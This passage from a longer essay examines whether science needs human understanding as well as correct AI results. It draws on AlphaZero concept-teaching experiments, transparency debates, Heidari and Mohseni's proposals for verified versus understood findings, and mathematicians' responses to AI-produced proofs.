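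Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, still considers readable models the most promising response to opacity in medicine. Grote argues that opacity is a problem if it makes a model less likely to work on new patients or leads doctors to make worse decisions with the model. Readable models have a clear advantage on the first point, because a doctor who sees "portable" in a rule will know that the rule may fail at another hospital. The experiment on the prices of flats gives some reason to doubt that readable models also lead to better decisions.

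### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

People might be able to learn from a system that is better than they are at a task. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the program's network represents many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

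AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and the network's activity at each position as a list of numbers, z. They then looked for weights that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. The concept is then at least as strongly present in the play that AlphaZero prefers. As with sparse autoencoders, the method favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

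Most of the candidates were of little use, so the researchers applied two filters. They first checked whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and testing whether its play improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether a concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

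Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later.

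| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2.

These are promising results from a very small study. Each grandmaster saw only about four puzzles per concept at each stage, so a single puzzle could change the score for a concept by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned just to look for strange moves, though the researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to show whether the grandmasters had learned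 the concepts or only to look for strange moves.

Chess is also an unusually favourable subject. The researchers could treat AlphaZero's move as correct because it plays better than any person, and they could generate as many examples as they needed. A biologist who wanted to learn a concept from a protein model would often have to run experiments to check whether the model was right.

### What an explanation may leave out

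An explanation that people can follow may leave out what makes a method better than people. Suppose that an AI system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 980 of 1,000 patients, and doctors do so for 900. Someone who follows a simple explanation of the system reaches the same diagnosis as the system for 920 patients. If the system was right about the other 80, that person is wrong about all of them. The person is then right about only 900 patients, no more than the doctors.

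There is some evidence that this happens. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength. The five features from the retina research may also miss much of what the best networks detect.

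Schut and colleagues avoided starting from human concepts, but their teachability filter has a similar effect because it discards any concept that the weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. The grandmasters' results therefore show that people can learn some of what makes AlphaZero strong, but they don't show how much.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing people's grasp of a machine's concept by asking them to predict how the machine will apply it to new examples. The grandmasters' final puzzles worked much the same way. For a medical system, the most useful examples would be cases where the system's conclusion differs from the doctors' and researchers later learn which was right. In the calculation above, testing the explanation on the 80 patients for whom it was wrong would reveal its failure immediately, while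 a random sample of ten patients would include none of those 80 about 43% of the time.

### Whether transparency justifies belief

Even a complete and accurate explanation might not give people a reason to believe a result. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, present transparency and computational reliabilism as competing grounds for relying on AI. According to the transparency view, people are justified in believing an output if they can see how the algorithm produced it. Durán objects that this is circular, because it justifies an output using the same functions that produced it. Wu and Zhang might have been able to show exactly which facial measurements led their network to label someone a criminal, but this would not have been a reason to think that the person was one.

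The objection is correct about learned models, even the most readable ones. Anyone can see that an earlier seizure adds one point to the 2HELPS2B score, but checking that a score of 1 means a risk of about 12% requires data on patients' outcomes. Hsiao and colleagues tested the score on 644 short EEG recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. No patient with a score of 0 had a seizure within a day. The seizure rate was 12% for a score of 1 and 100% for scores of 4 or more, though only five recordings scored that high.

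Durán's objection is less convincing when people have independent reasons to accept a method's steps, as they do with a proof or many of the equations in a climate model. Seeing how the method works then connects its result to what people already have reason to believe.

Transparency can also give people reasons *not* to believe a result. Durán mentions a possible reply that an explanation might show a face classifier ignoring everything scientifically relevant in the photographs. One serious fault can be enough to reject a method, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that the method works. An explanation may therefore be most useful for deciding what to test next. The text classifier's use of the word "Posting" was enough to show that nobody should trust its 94% score, but Ribeiro and colleagues had to collect 1,638 web pages to measure how badly it did elsewhere.

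## Whether science needs human understanding as well as correct results

Even when people have established that a result is correct, by testing a method thoroughly or checking a proof on several machines, something may be missing if nobody understands the result. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof of an old conjecture or the structure of a protein, but it gives no explanations, and people may be unable to work them out themselves. They think people should use the answers. But nobody in such a world could say why the vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

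Mathematicians came close to this situation in November 2026. A day after Alpöge released the proof, they knew the Riemann hypothesis was true, though even Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### Knowing a result and understanding it

People can know something by taking a reliable person's word for it, but they can't come to understand it this way, because each person has to grasp the explanation for themselves. Suppose a pupil learns from a reliable teacher that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². The pupil now knows this. To understand it, the pupil might picture a square of dots with *n* on each side. Adding a row, a column and a corner dot takes 2*n* + 1 dots, which is the next odd number, and makes the next square. The pupil can now answer questions that the teacher never mentioned. For example, the odd numbers from 11 to 19 must add up to 100 − 25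 = 75, because they turn a square of side 5 into a square of side 10.

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks built a definition of scientific understanding around this kind of ability. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, give its two criteria:

- People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a particular context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

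A physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

The philosopher Carl Hempel had dismissed understanding as a subjective by-product of science. That objection would be fair against a definition based on the feeling of understanding, which people can have about a false explanation. It applies less to de Regt and Dieks's definition, because a colleague can test whether someone can work out roughly what a theory implies.

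Philosophers also disagree about whether correct results or human understanding counts as scientific progress. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Finnur Dellsén argues that it progresses when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. A large archive of correct answers that nobody could explain would be great progress by Bird's standard. Whether it would be progress by Dellsén's standard depends on whether someone who looks up a prediction has grasped how to make it. Heidari and Mohseni think that person has not, and call such an archive only potential progress.

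### Why the understanding should be human

Many warnings about AI in science concern its mistakes. Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, assume instead that AI does the core tasks of science more accurately and efficiently than people, and with less bias. Any reason for people to lead research that holds under this assumption will still hold as models improve.

They argue that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in the service of human ends and values. The understanding is collective because no scientist grasps everything, and it is durable only if each generation passes it on. It has three dimensions:

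- *Comprehension*: people can explain a claim, its assumptions, the methods behind it and its limits.
- *Critical assessment*: people can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary.
- *Capability retention*: the community keeps the skills it needs, without depending completely on a particular AI system.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting human understanding as well as correct results. It is valuable in itself, it helps a community notice and correct failures, and it lets a society contest what it acts on, which self-government requires.

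The first reason will persuade only people who already value understanding for its own sake. The second fits awkwardly with the assumption that AI outperforms people, because better AI systems might also be better at finding failures. Those who give this reason answer that a system that is accurate in familiar areas may not be accurate in new ones, so people need a check that does not depend entirely on the system. That is convincing for a new drug, but less so for a formal proof, which a small kernel can check even if nobody understands it. Society also has little need to contest a theorem about prime numbers. In pure mathematics, the argument therefore depends mostly on the value of understanding itself.

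### A test for handing work to AI

From this aim, Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test:

1. *Human understanding*: researchers should give AI a task only if scientists, as a community, could still explain, defend and challenge the results for themselves, and would not lose the skills that this takes.
2. *Human direction*: accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

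The second part of the argument applies even to an AI system that knows exactly what people value. The argument includes a comparison with a system that could predict every election. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and choose.

The test gives different answers for different stages of research:

| Stage | What AI may do | What people should keep |
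|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest candidates | A named researcher chooses and can give reasons |
| Carrying out the study | Work that contains little of the understanding, such as screening papers for a review | Work that is itself the source of understanding, such as an ethnographer's relationship with the people studied |
| Checking the results | Most of the work | A grasp of the study and of any correction that changes the result |
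| Interpreting the results | Offer alternative readings | The final judgement |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A named reviewer evaluates the central argument |

Some of these rules would be impossible to enforce directly, because nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before consulting an AI system. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities and journals to test whether researchers can defend their work without AI, in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. They also want students to do the skill-building parts of research themselves until they are competent. In one experiment they cite, people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors in code. The AI help had not saved them significant time.

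The test is hard to apply to a search for something unknown until the search produces a result. Before Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could have said whether mathematicians would be able to understand it.

### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose two labels for results that arrive faster than people can absorb them. A *verified finding* is a claim whose correctness people have checked by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof. An *understood finding* is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest.

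Authors who report a result found by AI would state whether anyone can explain why it holds. Authors who rely on a finding that nobody understands would also say so, so that readers of later papers do not assume it is better understood than it is. Funders would pay for work that explains verified findings, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm, those that many other results depend on, and those that affect decisions about human goals.

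The Riemann hypothesis would get high priority because many published results assume it. Two labels may be too few in this case, because Rubinstein's guide explains only part of the argument. It would be useful to state on the label which part people understand.

Heidari and Mohseni suggest that the gap between verified and understood findings could indicate how much a field depends on AI. Suppose a field has 10,000 findings and people understand them all. Over the next ten years, AI adds 1,000 verified findings a year, and people explain 200 of them each year. The share that people understand falls from 100% to 60%, although they understand 2,000 more findings than before. A widening gap therefore shows growing dependence, but not necessarily a loss of understanding. To detect a loss, researchers would also have to check whether anyone could still explain the older results.

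### Delay that costs lives

If AI working alone could cure a disease years earlier, insisting that people lead the research would let patients die who could have been saved. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their labels limit what scientists may describe as understood, not what doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. They could likewise prescribe a treatment found by AI once it had passed clinical trials, while researchers looked for the explanation.

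This deals with treatments that already exist, but not with cases where human involvement slows the search. If a disease killed 10,000 people a month and a search led by people took six months longer, an effective cure would come too late for up to 60,000 people. For such cases they propose an urgent-need track, in which people would still set the goals but researchers may leave even the interpretation of results to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically to use the track. Researchers must disclose that decision and give the results priority for later study.

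Deciding what counts as exceptional would be difficult. Cancer kills millions of people every year, so much of ordinary medical research might qualify. Heidari and Mohseni also admit that their replies do not completely remove the cost, because money spent on explaining a treatment that works cannot be spent on finding another.

### Dependence on experts and on AI colleagues

Hardwig pointed out that scientists have always relied on experts whose work they could not check. Heidari and Mohseni see a difference between such an expert and an opaque AI system. The expert understands the subject, and other members of the community can ask questions and object to the answers, whereas with the AI system there may be nobody to ask.

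They make a similar point about skills that science has already lost. Few researchers can do by hand what their statistical software does, but specialists and teachers still understand the calculations. AI can take over a task and leave no one who understands it, and it can also take over the checking that would have revealed its errors.

A bolder objection is that AI systems might become members of the scientific community. If a system could explain its claims and criticise other people's, its understanding might count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities decide whom to admit and have changed these decisions before. They argue that AI systems cannot currently answer for their claims as scientists do, because the systems have no reputation at stake and the community cannot sanction them. Even full membership would not change Heidari and Mohseni's conclusion,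 because the aim they defend is human understanding.

That reply will seem circular to someone who thinks science aims at understanding, whether humans or machines have it. The argument about self-government gives the reply some independent support. People who had to decide whether to release a genetically altered mosquito would be in a poor position to weigh the risks if only machines understood the ecology. However, this argument supports human understanding only of matters people have to decide about, which is much less than all of science.

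### Whether reliability is enough

Philosophers have had a related argument about trust. Koskinen (2023) points out in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that, on a widely held view, scientists who cannot check each other's work must trust each other, and such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. If nobody understands everything a neural network has learned, there is no suitable person to trust.

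Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Ortmann argues that biologists can rely on it if tests have convincingly shown that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and if the researchers who ran the tests are trustworthy. They do not need to trust the network or find anyone who understands it.

Ortmann seems right about reliance, and the blind tests in the protein-prediction contests are the right kind of evidence for the argument. Heidari and Mohseni do not really dispute this, since they accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they regard understanding as a separate aim. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) likewise argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and drops the assumption that such knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

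#### Prediction as the goal

Instrumentalists judge a theory or model by how well it works, so they doubt that science needs human understanding as well as correct results. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman contrasted two cultures in statistics. One assumed a simple model of how the data arose, while the other treated the process as unknown and looked for the algorithm that predicted best. Breiman thought most statisticians belonged to the first culture and often drew doubtful conclusions, because a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to nature. He considered the goal to be accurate information rather than interpretability.

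Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised researchers not to solve a more general problem as an intermediate step to the one they want to solve. Someone who only wants to classify tumours, for example, does not need to first work out how tumours develop.

The success of learned weather models and protein models supports this approach. *Scientific slop* takes the rapid spread of AlphaFold as evidence that scientists "valued the result, not the process". But biologists could value accurate structures highly and still want to know why proteins fold as they do. Many of them use a predicted structure to find out how a protein works, so a prediction may help them understand the protein even if nobody can explain the prediction itself.

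Krenn and colleagues give the example of an AI system that finds the best possible material for batteries. The discovery could transform the industry, but chemists would have gained no understanding unless they could apply the underlying principles to other problems without a computer. An instrumentalist could answer that they need only ask the AI system about those problems too. That works as long as the system stays available and reliable, and somebody knows which questions are worth asking.

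### The dispute among mathematicians

Mathematicians have argued about this more openly than other scientists, because AI can now give them proofs that are certainly correct. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) says that proofs provide both certainty and an understanding of *why* a conclusion is true. It warns that automation could cause a permanent loss of understanding. Among other things, it suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

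In September, three days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems but described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, because nobody could have found the solution without it. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists feared that the rapid mass production of answers would interrupt this process.

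One of them was Terence Tao, who had been publicly optimistic about AI. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

#### Replies from mathematicians

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he wrote that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, want to understand in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their attitude was wrong.

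Gowers also describes how he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with cubes and looked at the differences between them, then at the differences between those differences:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He found that *n*th powers always lead to a constant row in this way, and that the constant is *n*!, or 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He did not prove the theorem, but discovering it himself helped him understand this part of mathematics much better later.

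The story supports the medallists' claim that people learn from working on problems, whether or not they solve them. It also suggests that people can learn from a problem that someone has already solved, since Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. But Gowers did not know that at the time, and he might have been less eager to work on the problem if he had.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a more enthusiastic reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood, and no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen compares this to finding a ship's longitude, once a great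 scientific challenge, which he says satellites have made trivial without anyone mourning the change.

The comparison with satellite navigation works for people who only want to use a result. Most sailors need to know where they are, not how the satellites work, and they can rely on engineers who understand the system and can repair it. The comparison works less well for people who study mathematics to find out why things are true, because a correct answer alone does not give them that explanation.

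In the second reply, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but blames mathematicians' own institutions. Universities have long judged researchers by their publication lists, and Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Critics of AI have a practical remedy here, because universities could give more credit for explaining results without waiting for AI companies to change.

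### If machines did all the science

In Humphreys's automated scenario, people might no longer take part in research at all. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined something similar in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story in *Nature* written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now make the discoveries and share them by a direct digital link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists now try to interpret this work. Some study cryptic translations of metahuman papers, some take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and others observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

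These scientists can still understand and test at least some of the metahumans' work, since experiments have confirmed one human interpretation of ten-year-old metahuman papers on genetics. But they have lost most of what Heidari and Mohseni call capability retention, because they could not have made the discoveries themselves. They also have no say in what the metahumans study. The fictional editor points out that metahumans might never think of looking for a therapy to raise ordinary adults to the metahumans' level, because they do not need one.

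In *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli (2023) rejects the idea that people would have to give up science in such a world. Norelli defines science as explaining nature to humans, so a machine that did not explain its discoveries to people would not be doing science. This definition would not make the metahumans' discoveries any less useful or any easier to follow, but it gives developers the goal of building machines that can explain what they find.

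#### Machines that understand and teach

Krenn and colleagues describe three ways in which computers could contribute to understanding. In two of them, people do the understanding. A computer can act as a microscope by simulating things that nobody can observe. It can also be a source of inspiration. For example, a computer search for new quantum experiments found one that produced much more entanglement, a type of link between particles, than the researchers had expected. They worked out why and can now use the principle without a computer.

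In the third role, the machine would be an "agent of understanding". Krenn and colleagues had found no example by 2022, but they proposed a test. A human or machine teacher explains a scientific theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately about the theory in various contexts. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher has understood the theory. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's chess moves offer some hope that machines can teach people new concepts, although AlphaZero gave them no explanations.

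The test has two weaknesses. Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something can always explain it to a person. But if some concepts are beyond the human mind, as Wolpert suggests, a machine could understand a theory that uses them and still fail the test. The test also doesn't check whether the machine's explanation is true. A persuasive machine could teach a false theory so well that the student's answers were as good as its own. Scientists would still have to check the theory against evidence.

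Good teaching would also take time. If a mathematician needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 722 papers with a machine's help, understanding them all would take about 28 years. Three hundred mathematicians could divide the papers and finish in about five weeks. The community would then understand the results, although no single member would understand all of them. If AI systems produced a hundred times as many papers, the same group would need more than nine years and would have to choose which papers were worth understanding.
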